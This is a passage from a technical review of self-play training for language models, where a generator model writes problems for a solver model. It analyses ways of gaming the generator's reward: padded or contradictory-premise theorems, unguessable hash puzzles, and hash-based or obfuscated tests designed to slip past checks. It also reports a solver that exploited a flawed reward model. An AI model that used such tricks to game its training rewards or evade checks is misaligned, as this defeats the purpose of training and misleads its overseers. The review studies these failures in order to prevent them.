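Suppose the solver has an even chance of proving each of two statements. Their solve rates are near one half, and the generator receives a difficulty score near 0.5 for each. If the solver then starts repeating one correct proof for the first statement and one incorrect proof for the second, its average accuracy is still 50%. But the solve rates are now 1 and 0, so the generator receives no reward for either statement. Any difficulty reward that is zero at solve rates of 0 and 1, including Absolute Zero's, has this weakness.

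Bailey and colleagues saw this when they trained the solver with CISPO, which, like GRPO, compares each attempt with the others on the same problem. The solver's entropy fell quickly, its solve rates clustered at 0 and 1, and the generator stopped learning. The fitted limit was essentially the same as for CISPO without generated problems. Training on correct proofs of the harder problems, as in the main runs, kept entropy stable.

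The researchers do not rule out CISPO or similar methods, but suggest adding an entropy bonus or a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. They also suspect that the solver's entropy and the generator's reward depend on each other, since a steady supply of new problems seemed to keep the solver's entropy from falling, which kept the generator supplied with reward.

### Whether the generator could game the Guide

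As with any reward, a generator could learn to earn a high quality score without writing useful problems. Bailey and colleagues wrote the Guide's instructions by trial and error. They ran a long test, read the problems it produced and told the Guide to mark down the flaws they found. The final instructions explicitly mention "or" clauses. The Guide is therefore good at catching faults the researchers had already seen, but it could miss new ones.

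The formula can give a hard, irrelevant statement the same reward as a helpful one of medium difficulty. A statement unrelated to its target can have a relevance of 1, and with a simple conclusion and no redundant premises it still gets $Q = 1 + 2 + 1 = 4$, half the maximum. If the solver proves it once in eight attempts, the reward is 3.5. A statement that is directly useful for the target, with relevance 4, an equally simple conclusion and no redundant premises, gets $Q = 7$. If the solver proves it half the time, its reward is also 3.5.

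Contradictory premises could be a subtler loophole. In logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a generator could copy the target's conclusion, add two premises with a hard-to-notice conflict, and get a statement that is relevant, tidy and provable. The proof would only have to derive the contradiction and would teach nothing about the target. The Guide's instructions penalise premises that the proof doesn't need, but this proof would need both.

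There is no evidence that SGS's generator found either loophole. The average quality score started high and stayed there, while the growth in reward came mainly from difficulty. This is only somewhat reassuring, because a generator that exploited flaws in the Guide's scoring would also get high quality scores. The number of targets proved is a better test because the Guide has no influence over Lean, and that number kept rising. But the generator could still have been writing a growing share of useless problems while the rest kept improving the solver.

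The name "self-guided" also slightly overstates the method's independence from other models. At first the Guide followed its output format only 54.7% of the time, so the researchers trained it on 2,048 examples written by GPT-4.1 mini. This raised the figure above 99%, but it may also have given the Guide some of GPT-4.1 mini's criteria for a good problem.

Bailey and colleagues expect a fixed Guide to be inadequate for the hardest targets, because what counts as a helpful problem changes as the solver improves. They propose training the Guide on examples from the run, with high scores for statements that soon led to a proof of their target. J-Zero's fixed judge levelled off after three rounds, which suggests the concern is reasonable. But timing is a noisy label, since the solver might have proved the target anyway.

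### Earlier signs in theorem proving

The risk of needlessly complicated problems was apparent a year before SGS. *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025), by two researchers who later worked on SGS, describes a self-play prover with a rule against such problems. Its generator takes a theorem that the solver has proved and a lemma from the proof, and writes a new conjecture. A conjecture counts as a good example for the generator only if its solve rate is above zero and at most 1/4, and its proof uses the lemma.

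The rule, which the researchers call an elegancy filter, divides the length of the shortest proof by the length of the conjecture and discards the 20% of conjectures with the lowest ratios. A 200-word statement with a 20-word proof has a ratio of 0.1, so the filter would probably discard it. Padding a conclusion with irrelevant alternatives produces this kind of long statement with a short proof. But the cut-off is relative, so if every conjecture became longer, the filter would still discard only a fifth of them. SGS's Guide, by contrast, gives an overcomplicated statement a score of zero regardless of the others.

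Dong and Ma also foresaw that the generator might keep rewriting one well-rewarded conjecture. They therefore give more weight to conjectures that resemble the statements the solver has not yet proved, which keeps algebra, number theory and calculus all represented. They also remove some prompts whose lemma appears too often. But *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that STP's conjectures still cluster in particular topics, even when the starting theorems are varied.

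STP proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 statements, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier system. The two systems came from different groups, so self-play may not account for the whole gap. Dong and Ma attribute the gain to a denser training signal. At one point, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at the unproved statements succeeded, while the solver proved at least 47% of the generated conjectures. But generating more provable problems does not always help. Removing the Guide from SGS increased the supply of provable problems but not the number of targets proved. On SGS's own targets, STP led for roughly the first million sampled outputs, and SGS led after that.

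*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) describes Minimo (2024) as learning to prove theorems from scratch, with a generator that can choose only symbols that keep the conjecture well-formed. This makes every conjecture grammatical but doesn't ensure a worthwhile theorem. Minimo trained for five rounds. Dong and Ma say that they needed explicit measures for variety and relevance in STP because it trained for more than 50.

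### Repetition that the wording hides

A Guide that scores one problem at a time can't detect that the generator has written the same problem many times. SGS gets some variety by giving the generator a different target each time. R-Zero has no targets and relies on its penalty for questions that share wording with others in the same batch.

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) identified two gaps in that penalty. It ignores earlier batches, so the generator can return to an old question. It also compares words rather than methods. For example, one question might describe chickens and rabbits with 35 heads and 94 legs, and another 35 cars and motorcycles with 94 wheels. Finding the number of rabbits takes the same two equations as finding the number of cars, and both answers are 12. The two questions share few words, so a solver could practise one method repeatedly while the penalty stayed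 low.

To measure this, the researchers had GPT-4o compare each new question with the three most similar earlier ones. In R-Zero, the share it labeled duplicates rose from 71% to 84% during training. These levels are probably too high, because the researchers told GPT-4o to count any two problems with the same core technique as duplicates and to choose "duplicate" when in doubt. Part of the rise could come from the growing store of old questions, since a larger store is more likely to contain a close match. But the store also grew in R-Diverse, where the share fell from 59% to 53%.

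R-Diverse adds a memory of past questions and compares questions by their solutions. A coding model turns each question into a short Python program with neutral variable names, so the rabbits and the cars produce nearly the same code. A second model turns the program into a list of numbers, and the system measures similarity between these lists. The generator then loses

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\ m - 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\ a - 0.25),$$

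where $m$ is the similarity to the closest past question and $a$ is the average similarity to all of them. With $m = 0.9$ and $a = 0.45$, the penalty is 0.3. The difficulty reward in this version peaks at 0.5, so a close repeat loses more than half of the most it could earn. The solver also reviews old questions, which make up 30% of its training data.

| Average mathematics score | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
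|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| R-Zero, 3 rounds | 49.1 | 54.7 |
| R-Zero, 5 rounds | 42.9 | 53.1 |
| R-Diverse, 3 rounds | 50.7 | 55.4 |
| R-Diverse, 5 rounds | 52.6 | 56.5 |

After three rounds, R-Diverse's lead over R-Zero is small enough that it could be due to chance. After five rounds, the lead is 9.7 points on the smaller model, mainly because R-Zero has lost nearly everything it gained. R-Diverse's memory and its comparison of problems by solution can each prevent most of that loss without the other. The smaller model reached 49.6 without the memory and 50.5 without the comparison by solution.

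The questions also kept getting harder. Scored against GPT-4o's answers, the untrained model solved 47.5% of the first round's questions and 39.0% of the fifth's, while the current solver stayed near 50% in every round.

Harder and more varied questions can still be unsound. Li and colleagues print a series of questions to illustrate growing sophistication. The one from round five defines a number $n$ as "super-divisible" if, for every divisor $d$ of $n$, the remainder of $\phi(n)$ on division by $d$ is prime. ($\phi(n)$ counts the whole numbers from 1 to $n$ that share no factor with $n$ other than 1.) The task is to find the smallest such $n$ with a further property. But 1 divides every number, and division by 1 always leaves a remainder of 0, which is not prime, so no number is super-divisible and the question has no answer.

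### Blocking part of the vocabulary

Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, made repetition harder to produce rather than penalising it. Their method randomly blocks 15% or 25% of the generator's tokens, apart from those needed for formatting, and draws a new selection for every batch, so a phrase the generator overuses is unavailable much of the time. The block applies both when the generator trains and when it writes questions for the solver. Sampling more randomly did not work, because at the settings they tried the generator could no longer fill a batch with valid questions.

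The experiment applied vocabulary dropout to a version of R-Zero in which the generator's own answer serves as the reference. Without dropout, nearly all of the damage happened between the first and second rounds. The average solve rate on the generator's questions rose from 0.50 to 0.86 with a 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.71 to 0.92 with an 8-billion-parameter model, so most questions became too easy for the gate, which admits solve rates between 0.3 and 0.7. A measure of repeated wording hardly changed. With dropout, a measure of the effective number of question types was about 15 higher at both model sizes.

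The effect on the solver depended on its size. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks and three training runs.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30.1 | 38.9 |
| R-Zero | 38.3 | 39.4 |
| R-Zero, 15% of tokens blocked | 39.3 | 41.1 |
| R-Zero, 25% of tokens blocked | 36.5 | 43.8 |

The best result is a gain of 4.4 points for the larger model. Based on the published standard errors, the uncertainty in that gain is about 1.7 points if the benchmarks vary independently. Over four-fifths of the gain comes from three small tests of 30 or 40 questions each. For the smaller model, lighter blocking added one point and heavier blocking lost almost two, so a researcher would have to tune the amount for each model. Dineen and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to phrase an idea when some words are missing.

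Dropout blocks tokens, which could have added variety by making questions incoherent. GPT-4.1 mini checked the final questions that passed the gate. In the larger model's runs, it judged 465 of 510 questions (91%) well-posed without dropout and 1,112 of 1,408 (79%) with it. Dropout lowered the share of well-posed questions but more than doubled their number. The well-posed questions were also more varied with dropout, so incoherent questions don't account for all of the extra variety.

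The researchers also tested the questions separately from the rest of the process. They trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on the last round's questions from the larger model's runs, keeping only those whose answers GPT-5 mini confirmed. The model scored 41.3 with questions from vocabulary dropout and 38.2 with questions from ordinary R-Zero. The vocabulary-dropout questions therefore seem to be better, although some of the benefit may come from having more usable questions rather than more varied ones.

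Vocabulary dropout, which pushes the generator towards more varied questions, lowered the average by 1.4 points when an 8-billion-parameter generator was paired with a 4-billion-parameter solver. Dineen and colleagues think the larger generator's questions were already poorly suited to the solver's ability, and that pushing for more variety made this worse.

R-Zero failed on different models in the two sets of experiments. In R-Diverse's comparison, five rounds of R-Zero left the 4-billion-parameter model where it started and the 8-billion-parameter model almost 4 points better. In the vocabulary-dropout comparison, the smaller model kept a gain of 8 points and the larger one gained only half a point. The benchmarks, batch sizes and sources of reference answers all differed, and neither group varied them one at a time. It is therefore still unclear how much of R-Zero's decline comes from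 repetition rather than from wrong reference answers or an unsuitable setting.

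## Why the generator's incentives can diverge from the solver's learning

Padded theorems and repeated questions both earned the generator reward. A difficulty reward depends only on how often the solver succeeds now, so the generator can earn it with problems that don't help the solver succeed more often later, which is the purpose of training. Treating the generator and solver as players in a game makes it easier to see how far the generator's reward can diverge from the solver's learning.

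### When the generator gains what the solver loses

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain always equals the other's loss. Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, set up such a game for open-ended requests. One model plays both roles. The generator writes a request $q$, the solver writes a response $a$, and a reward model scores the response as $R(q,a)$. The objective is

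$$\min_{\text{generator}}\ \max_{\text{solver}}\ \mathbb{E}\,[R(q,a)].$$

The solver learns to raise the score and the generator learns to lower it. If $V(q)$ is the average score of the solver's responses to a request $q$, the generator's reward is $-V(q)$.

The raw-error reward creates the same game for problems with right and wrong answers. The solver earns $s$ on average and the generator earns $1-s$. Because the total is always 1, the players are just as opposed as in a zero-sum game.

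Unlike a chess player, the generator can win by writing a request that has no good response. An unanswerable question paired with any answer at all could be an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

Kuba and colleagues added two things to prevent this kind of play. The first is a KL-divergence penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which discourages the generator from producing meaningless strings but does not rule out impossible tasks. After 500 iterations, one published request was for an explanation of how Montessori and traditional classrooms differ. After 1,000, another was for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using one 12-litre scuba tank.

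Even with the penalty, some runs ended in what the researchers call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, whether or not code was useful. Here the solver exploited a flaw in the reward model, so a faulty reward model can corrupt the solver as well as the generator.

Their second addition was a quality score. The starting model rates each request and response together from 0 to 7, with two points for a clear request and five for a helpful response. Both players receive the average rating, $V_Q(q)$:

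$$r_{\text{generator}} = -V(q) + V_Q(q), \qquad r_{\text{solver}} = V(q) + V_Q(q).$$

The two players' rewards add up to $2V_Q(q)$, so the game is no longer zero-sum. The players still compete over the reward model's score, but both gain from an exchange that the starting model rates highly. Kuba and colleagues report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely.

They tested both versions on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. GPT-4o compared each trained model's responses with the original model's on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. Because ties count separately, the original model would win about 33% of the time against itself.

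| Training | Win rate, starting from the original model | Win rate, starting from the GRPO-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on existing instructions | 40.9% | 40.9% (no further training) |
| Zero-sum self-play | 40.1% | 40.0% |
| Self-play with the quality score | 40.6% | 43.1% |

The quality score made little difference from the first starting point. From the second, it turned a small loss into a gain of 2.2 points. A win rate near 40% on 805 instructions has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the evidence for the quality score is modest.

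Other systems also make the generator and solver less directly opposed. Chu and colleagues describe J-Zero as adversarial but not strictly zero-sum, because the penalties for repetition and bad formatting apply only to the generator. Lu and colleagues treat their answerability check as a cooperative step that comes before the two roles compete.

### When the generator aims for a target solve rate

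Absolute Zero and R-Zero set up a different game, in which the generator's expected reward is highest when the solver's success probability $p$ equals some value $p^*$. This value is about 0.26 for Absolute Zero with eight attempts and 0.5 for R-Zero. The solver's expected reward is always highest at $p = 1$.

The generator's and solver's interests only partly align. Suppose the generator's reward peaks when the solver's success rate is $p^* = 0.26$. If the solver succeeds 5% of the time, both gain when that rate rises. At 60%, the solver still gains from a rise, but the generator gains from a fall.

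This removes the incentive to write impossible problems, but the reward still depends on the solver's current success rate, not on how much that rate changes. Suppose the solver gets two problems right 26% of the time, and it is about to master one but will never improve on the other. The generator receives the same reward for both today. It will soon stop being rewarded for the learnable problem and have to find a replacement, while the unlearnable one will continue to bring the same reward.

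### Rewarding a model for writing bugs

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the generator unusual freedom. The generator works inside a real software repository and introduces a bug that the solver must repair. A single 32-billion-parameter model from Meta plays both roles.

The generator submits five files:

- a patch that introduces the bug
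- a script that runs the tests
- a list of the test files it uses
- a program that reads the test results
- a patch that removes or weakens tests so that they no longer catch the bug

The solver sees the broken code and the reverse of the last patch, which shows the tests it has to pass. It gets no natural-language description of the bug.

Before the solver starts, the system checks that the chosen tests pass on the original code and that a minimum number fail once the bug is in place. Some of those failures must disappear when the weakening patch is applied. The system also restores each changed file on its own, and at least one failing test must then pass, which shows that the file contributes to the bug. Before marking a repair, the system restores the original test files so that the solver can't pass by editing them.

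With $s$ measured over eight attempts, the generator earns

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if a check fails,} \\ -0.8 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1, \\ 1 - 1.8s & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For valid bugs, this reward is Absolute Zero's multiplied by 1.8 and then lowered by 0.8. This rescaling does not move the peak, so $p^*$ is again about 0.26, though Wei and colleagues put it at around 0.2. The main change is that a valid bug nobody repairs is now penalized almost as heavily as an invalid one.

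Self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two benchmarks of real software problems. The self-play model also stayed ahead of a version trained on human-written issues and tests. But the same paper argues in an appendix that a sufficiently capable generator could stop the solver from learning anything useful.

### The dominant-strategy argument

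A dominant strategy is one that is best for a player whatever the other player does. The argument has four steps:

1. The generator's expected reward depends only on the solver's probability of success, and it peaks at $p^*$.
2. The generator can write a problem that the solver gets right with probability $p^*$ whatever the solver does.
3. Writing that problem therefore earns the generator its maximum against any solver.
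4. Nothing the solver tries can improve its chances, so it learns nothing useful from the problem.

The first step follows from the reward formula, so the argument depends mostly on the second. Wei and colleagues support the second step with a series of tricks, each of which gets around a rule that would block the previous trick.

The simplest trick is a test that passes at random with probability $p^*$. A rule that tests must be deterministic would block this, but the test could instead pass or fail based on a hash of the solver's code, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. If the original code must also pass, the test can make an exception for that code's hash.

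Even if the generator can't modify the tests, it could put a random failure in the program itself and obfuscate the whole codebase so that the solver can't find the fault.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this last trick is not technically a dominant strategy, because the solver could make the code worse, although it has no reason to. The trick also assumes that the solver can't see through the obfuscation, so "whatever the solver does" covers only what this particular solver is able to do. The hash-based test wouldn't work if all eight repairs were identical, because they would all pass or all fail and the generator would miss its target.

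Their system restores the original test files, which blocks the simplest version. But the generator still writes the script that runs the tests and the program that reads the results, and it could perhaps hide a hash-based rule in either.

The fourth step may understate the harm. If two of eight attempts pass by luck, GRPO still makes the solver more likely to repeat whatever they contain. These updates should cancel out on average, but each one changes the solver's weights. The marks vary as much as they would on a good problem of the same difficulty, so their variance can't be used to detect lucky passes.

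A real generator might not find such a strategy. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces occasionally, and Wei and colleagues suggest that even a superintelligent generator might miss these strategies if it did not know how its training worked.

Their experiments give little reason to expect the generator to exploit its reward in short runs. When they replaced the solve-rate reward with one that depended only on passing the checks, the results were almost as good. They suspect that the generator can learn too little about what makes a bug hard from a single noisy number. If so, it probably would not learn to exploit the reward either, at least in the 150 steps they ran. The good results are therefore weak evidence that the incentive would stay harmless in longer training.

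### A question that can only be guessed

A generator can hold the solver near $p^*$ without controlling any tests. For example, it could ask a solver without tools for the remainder when a sentence's SHA-256 hash (a widely used cryptographic hash) is divided by 5. The question is clear, the answer is unique, and a computer can check it instantly.

The solver has no realistic way to work it out. SHA-256 applies 64 rounds of operations to 32-bit numbers, and Absolute Zero's limit of 8,096 tokens per response would leave about 126 tokens for each round. A guess is right 20% of the time. Under Absolute Zero's formula with eight attempts, the expected reward is

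$$(1 - 0.2) - (1 - 0.2)^8 = 0.80 - 0.17 = 0.63,$$

compared with a maximum of 0.65 for any problem. Dividing by 4 instead of 5 would bring the reward even closer to the maximum. If the target were one half, as in R-Zero, the generator could ask whether the hash is odd or even. Changing the target solve rate does not remove the problem.

Such a question would pass most of the filters described so far because it is well-posed, has a correct reference answer and is neither too easy nor impossible. The solver might memorise the remainder for one sentence, but that would not help it with the next.

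The strategy works only if the solver's guesses vary. If the solver always answered 3, it would still be right on about a fifth of these questions, but its solve rate on each one would be 0 or 1, so the generator would get no reward. Bailey and colleagues saw the same loss of signal when their solver stopped varying its proofs.

Absolute Zero would reject a literal hash puzzle, because Zhao and colleagues forbid 15 Python modules and functions, including the hashing modules `hashlib` and `bcrypt`. They describe the list as protecting the Python environment from harmful programs, so blocking hash puzzles may be a side effect.

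Banning modules by name doesn't stop a generator from writing its own hash, because a hash is made of ordinary arithmetic. For example, a program could start with 7 and repeat the following step a thousand times: square the number, add 1, and keep the remainder on division by 1,000,003. It could then return the final number's remainder on division by 5. The program needs no modules and always gives the same output, but a solver would have about eight tokens to work out each step. A limit on running time might catch this loop, but there is no general test for whether a program has a shortcut that the solver could learn.

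Python also has a built-in `hash` function that programs can call without importing a module. Its value for a given piece of text normally stays the same while Python is running but changes when Python restarts. Absolute Zero's determinism check calls the program twice without restarting Python, so it could admit a problem whose answer changes after a restart.

These puzzles are illustrations of the incentive, not failures that anyone observed in Absolute Zero.

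### Making one kind of problem harder forever

Wei and colleagues also describe a much simpler strategy, in which a "tunnel-vision" generator adjusts difficulty in only one way. In multiplication, for example, it can add digits whenever the solver improves. The solver learns something at first, but it presumably can't learn to multiply arbitrarily long numbers, so its accuracy eventually settles at the generator's target.

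A generator can also make a problem harder by chaining tasks together and requiring the solver to get all of them right. A solver that succeeds on each task 80% of the time will complete a chain of six about 26% of the time. If its accuracy rises to 90%, a chain of 13 brings the rate back to about 25%. The "or" clauses in SGS's theorems similarly added difficulty without adding much mathematics.

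Wei and colleagues do not want self-play to explore the game fully, as it does in chess, because the generator can win in ways that teach the solver nothing. They recommend basing problems on large and varied collections of real material, such as code repositories or documents. They also recommend keeping the generator close to the behaviour its instructions originally produced, while letting it learn to pass the checks and roughly adjust difficulty. Real material makes natural problems easier to write, but a generator can still obfuscate a real repository, so the second recommendation matters more when the generator is capable.

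Finally, they advise against using self-play to improve natural language without continued contact with human language, because two copies of a model could develop a way of communicating that works for them but not for people. The AlpacaEval results are mixed on this point. When Kuba and colleagues continued training the GRPO model with the quality score, its win rate rose from 28.7% to 46.3% on a set of conversational questions but fell on a set of typical chatbot requests. They attribute the fall to the generator's tendency to write orderly, structured prompts.

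### When self-play can keep expanding what a solver can prove

*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, by Thomas Chen and Zhiyuan Li, sets out conditions under which a generator and solver provably keep making progress. The two roles cooperate, and the generator has no reward to exploit. It moves at random from a theorem the solver has learned to a similar one.

The paper represents theorems as points in a graph and links two theorems when any solver would find them about equally hard. A theorem counts as learned when the solver's success probability on it reaches $\theta$. The guarantee requires five conditions.

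| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Starting data | a supply of theorems with known proofs |
| Training | after training on enough proved theorems, the solver proves similar ones with probability at least $\theta$, except for a small share $\varepsilon$ |
| Continuity | for every possible solver, the success probabilities on two linked theorems differ by at most $\theta/2$ |
| Access | the generator can list every theorem linked to a given one |
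| Connectivity | there are infinitely many theorems, each with finitely many links, and at least a fixed share of the links from any finite group lead out of that group |

Suppose $\theta = 0.5$. A solver that has learned a theorem proves it at least half the time, so by continuity it proves any linked theorem at least a quarter of the time. In eight attempts, it then has about a 90% chance or better of finding at least one proof. The proof checker confirms the proof, the new theorem joins the training data, and the next round starts from there.

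If at least a share $1/\kappa$ of the links from any finite group lead outside it, then with high probability the number of theorems learned after $t$ rounds is at least

$$C\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1 - \frac{1}{2\kappa^2}}\right)^{2t},$$

where $C$ depends mainly on the starting data. The number grows exponentially as long as $\varepsilon < 1/(2\kappa^2)$. If half the links always lead outside, the training error $\varepsilon$ must be below 12.5%, and an error of 5% guarantees growth of about 18% per round. If only a tenth lead outside, the error must be below 0.5%.

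One example in the paper is the discrete logarithm problem, finding the exponent $z$ for which $g^z$ equals a given target. Multiplying the target by $g$ raises the answer by one, so a solver that can handle one target can handle the next. These links between targets are easy to list, but they form a ring, so each round can reach at most two new theorems. Similar difficulty alone is therefore not enough to make the number of reachable theorems grow exponentially.

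#### Why the number of theorems can mislead

Exponential growth in the number of problems can also be worthless. Appending a digit to each number in a multiplication problem gives 100 new versions, so a generator that focuses narrowly on multiplication could add enormous numbers of true statements without adding a new idea. Chen and Li give increasingly complex arithmetic as an example of this problem.

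They therefore count the theorems within a few links of something the solver has learned, which they interpret as theorems it could prove with a few extra steps of reasoning. To encourage a generator to expand that set, they propose a variety measure for its training problems. Pick a training theorem at random and follow $\tau$ random links. Let $\mu_\tau(x)$ be the probability of ending at theorem $x$, and let $\pi(x)$ be the share of time that an endless random walk would spend there. The measure is

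$$\text{Div} = \left[\sum_x \frac{\mu_\tau(x)^2}{\pi(x)}\right]^{-1}.$$

The score is roughly the share of the graph that the training problems reach in $\tau$ steps, with a maximum of 1. For example, 200 theorems might form two groups of 100, with every pair linked inside a group and almost no links between the groups. Six training theorems from one group then score about 0.5 at $\tau = 1$, while three from each group score about 1. At $\tau = 0$, both sets score 0.03 because each contains six of the 200 theorems.

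Chen and Li's improved generator chooses among a theorem's neighbours to maximise this measure, which makes it more likely to leave a crowded group. Chen and Li prove that it has an advantage on a very regular kind of graph. If each group has 100 theorems and each theorem has one link to each of three other groups, an ordinary random step leaves the group about 3% of the time, while the improved generator leaves roughly 75% of the time.

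#### Which conditions are hard to verify

Continuity is the hardest condition to test because it covers every solver that training could produce. Measuring one model's success on two theorems can only rule out a link between them. The access condition is also hard to test, because the generator must list neighbours that nobody knows how to identify. A language model prompted for a similar theorem may return one that looks similar but is far harder.

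The training condition is plausible for a single round, but the theorem requires it to hold in every round. In their tunnel-vision argument, Wei and colleagues assume instead that a solver eventually stops improving on longer versions of the same task. They are probably right about real models, since a model with a fixed number of weights and a limited output length can't write ever-longer proofs.

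Connectivity is a condition on every finite group of theorems, so no experiment can confirm it. It also does not guarantee variety in the ordinary sense. Two infinite families of theorems, such as arithmetic and geometry, could satisfy it with only one link between them, as long as each family kept branching. The solver could then learn exponentially many arithmetic theorems without learning any geometry.

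Even if all five conditions held, the guarantee would apply only to a generator that follows a fixed random rule. A generator trained on a difficulty reward can change which neighbours it chooses, and the theorem does not limit how narrow those choices become.

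## Rewarding improvement instead of error

A hash puzzle can earn a generator nearly the maximum difficulty reward even though the solver learns nothing from it. The alternative is to reward the generator for how much training on its problems improves the solver. The generator would then earn roughly nothing for hash puzzles, because training on them would not make the solver better at anything else.

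In the ideal version, a copy of the solver trains on a set $X$ of generated problems and then takes a test on a set $D$ of problems that the researchers care about. The generator earns the change in accuracy:

$$R(X) = \operatorname{Acc}(\theta'_X, D) - \operatorname{Acc}(\theta, D),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the solver's weights before training on $X$ and $\theta'_X$ for its weights afterwards. If the solver gets 12 of 64 target problems right before and 15 after, the reward is 3/64, or about 0.047. Ambiguity, wrong reference answers and repetition need no rules of their own, because each lowers the reward to the extent that it stops the solver from improving.

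This reward takes a lot of compute to measure, since each value requires a training run instead of a few attempts at a problem. It is also noisy. If a solver's true accuracy rises from 2% to 3%, the expected number of correct answers on 64 problems rises from 1.3 to 1.9, and chance often changes the count by one. The reward is also given to the generated set as a whole, so one excellent problem among 63 useless ones gets the same reward as they do.

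### Measuring improvement by training copies of the solver

Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, built this reward with few shortcuts. Their system, SOAR, starts from mathematics problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct failed in all of 128 attempts. Half serve as targets during training and half as a final test. The generator and solver start as copies of the same model, and each round has five steps:

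1. The generator writes four sets of 64 questions with answers. Its prompt lists some areas of mathematics but none of the target problems.
2. Four copies of the solver train on each set, for ten updates of eight questions each.
3. Each copy attempts 64 target problems once. A set's reward is the average gain of its four copies over the current solver.
4. The generator's update makes questions from the better sets more likely and questions from the worse sets less likely.
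5. If the average reward over the last three rounds exceeds 0.01, a copy trained on the best set replaces the current solver. Otherwise the solver goes back to where it was.

A round therefore contains 16 training runs, and a full experiment has up to 200 rounds. It used 32 high-end GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, or roughly 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours, for a model of only 3 billion parameters. Over the experiment, the generator received at most 800 different reward values. The 0.01 threshold is smaller than one extra correct answer out of 64, so it is meaningful only because it applies to an average over 48 training runs.

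Sundaram and colleagues tested the generator by training fresh solvers on the target problems plus 128 generated questions. The table gives the share of test problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, with standard deviations across runs. MATH and HARP are collections of competition problems, and SOAR trained on each separately. SOAR did not use OlympiadBench to train the generator.

| Fresh solver's training data | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
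|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 ± 1.3 | 6.4 ± 0.0 | 5.8 ± 1.0 |
| Target problems only | 9.6 ± 2.6 | 8.2 ± 1.0 | 6.9 ± 2.7 |
| Plus questions from a difficulty-rewarded generator | 14.1 ± 7.5 | 9.6 ± 2.1 | 9.1 ± 5.2 |
| Plus questions from SOAR's generator | 19.1 ± 3.7 | 11.2 ± 1.7 | 9.0 ± 4.0 (MATH), 11.1 ± 2.9 (HARP) |
| Plus 128 real MATH problems | 21.8 ± 0.9 | 11.9 ± 0.9 | 14.6 ± 1.4 |

The untrained model scores above zero because 32 new attempts sometimes succeed where 128 earlier ones failed. SOAR's questions roughly doubled the score on MATH compared with training on the target problems alone. With four times as many attempts on the target problems, the score reached only 12.4, so extra sampling does not explain the gain. The solver remained weak, though, solving 1.6% of the MATH test problems on a single attempt, compared with 0.5% after training on the target problems alone.

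The advantage over the difficulty reward is harder to interpret. Sundaram and colleagues trained only three generators with that reward, and the questions from one of them produced little or no progress on any of the three collections. The reward uses Absolute Zero's formula over 32 attempts, and by the calculation given earlier, its expected value peaks when the solver gets a question right about 11% of the time. Their summary of the work, *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, instead describes it as favouring questions that the solver gets right about half the time. They also gave every question the average reward of its set, to match SOAR, although a difficulty reward can score each question separately. A better-tuned difficulty reward might have narrowed the gap.

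### How wrong answers can be mostly harmless

Most of the questions that helped the solver had wrong reference answers. Sundaram and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, check samples of the questions. The "promoted sets" below are the question sets that led SOAR to replace its solver. The variety score estimates the number of distinct ideas in 128 questions.

| Source of questions | Well-posed | Correct answer | Variety | MATH score |
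|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty-rewarded generator | 63.5% | 55.5% | 11 | 14.1 |
| SOAR's generator | 70.0% | 36.5% | 32–35 | 19.1 |
| SOAR's promoted sets | 64.6% | 32.8% | 28 | 18.9 |

The researchers conclude from this that a question's structure, and whether it is well-posed, matter more than whether its answer is right. The table supports the part about answers better than the part about structure and well-posedness. The difficulty-rewarded questions had far more correct answers than the promoted sets and did worse, but they were almost exactly as well-posed and differed much more in variety. An experiment to isolate the effect of correct answers would have to keep the questions fixed and correct only the answers.

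The finding seems to contradict the collapses and declines that followed from bad problems in other systems. Several features of SOAR can reconcile them:

- If no attempt matches a wrong reference, the update depends only on a small bonus for correct formatting. Solvers trained on the target problems alone also received that bonus and gained only about two points, so formatting does not explain SOAR's result.
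- The generator earns less for sets that make the solver worse, unlike the generator in Pu and colleagues' experiments.
- The solver sees few wrong references. On MATH it trained on generated questions for 64 steps and then switched to the real target problems, whose answers are correct. On HARP, 128 generated questions were mixed with 714 real ones.
- The test covers only problems that the solver almost always failed. If wrong references damaged its accuracy on easier problems, this test would not detect it.

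A small amount of training on wrong reference answers therefore seems tolerable when the solver also trains on real problems and the generator's reward falls if the wrong answers make the solver worse. SOAR's results don't show that a solver could train for many rounds on answers that are mostly wrong.

### Estimating the effect from a single update

Training 16 copies per round is practical only for small models and short runs. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSER*, estimate a question's effect without training a copy at all. (The lead author, Siyu Chen, is not the Chen of *Self-Questioning Language Models*.)

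Their estimate uses gradients. The gradient of the solver's accuracy is a list with one number per weight, each giving the rate at which expected accuracy changes when that weight increases slightly. If a question would change the weights by a small amount $\Delta_q$, the change in accuracy on the target problems is approximately

$$J(\theta + \Delta_q) - J(\theta) \approx \nabla J(\theta) \cdot \Delta_q,$$

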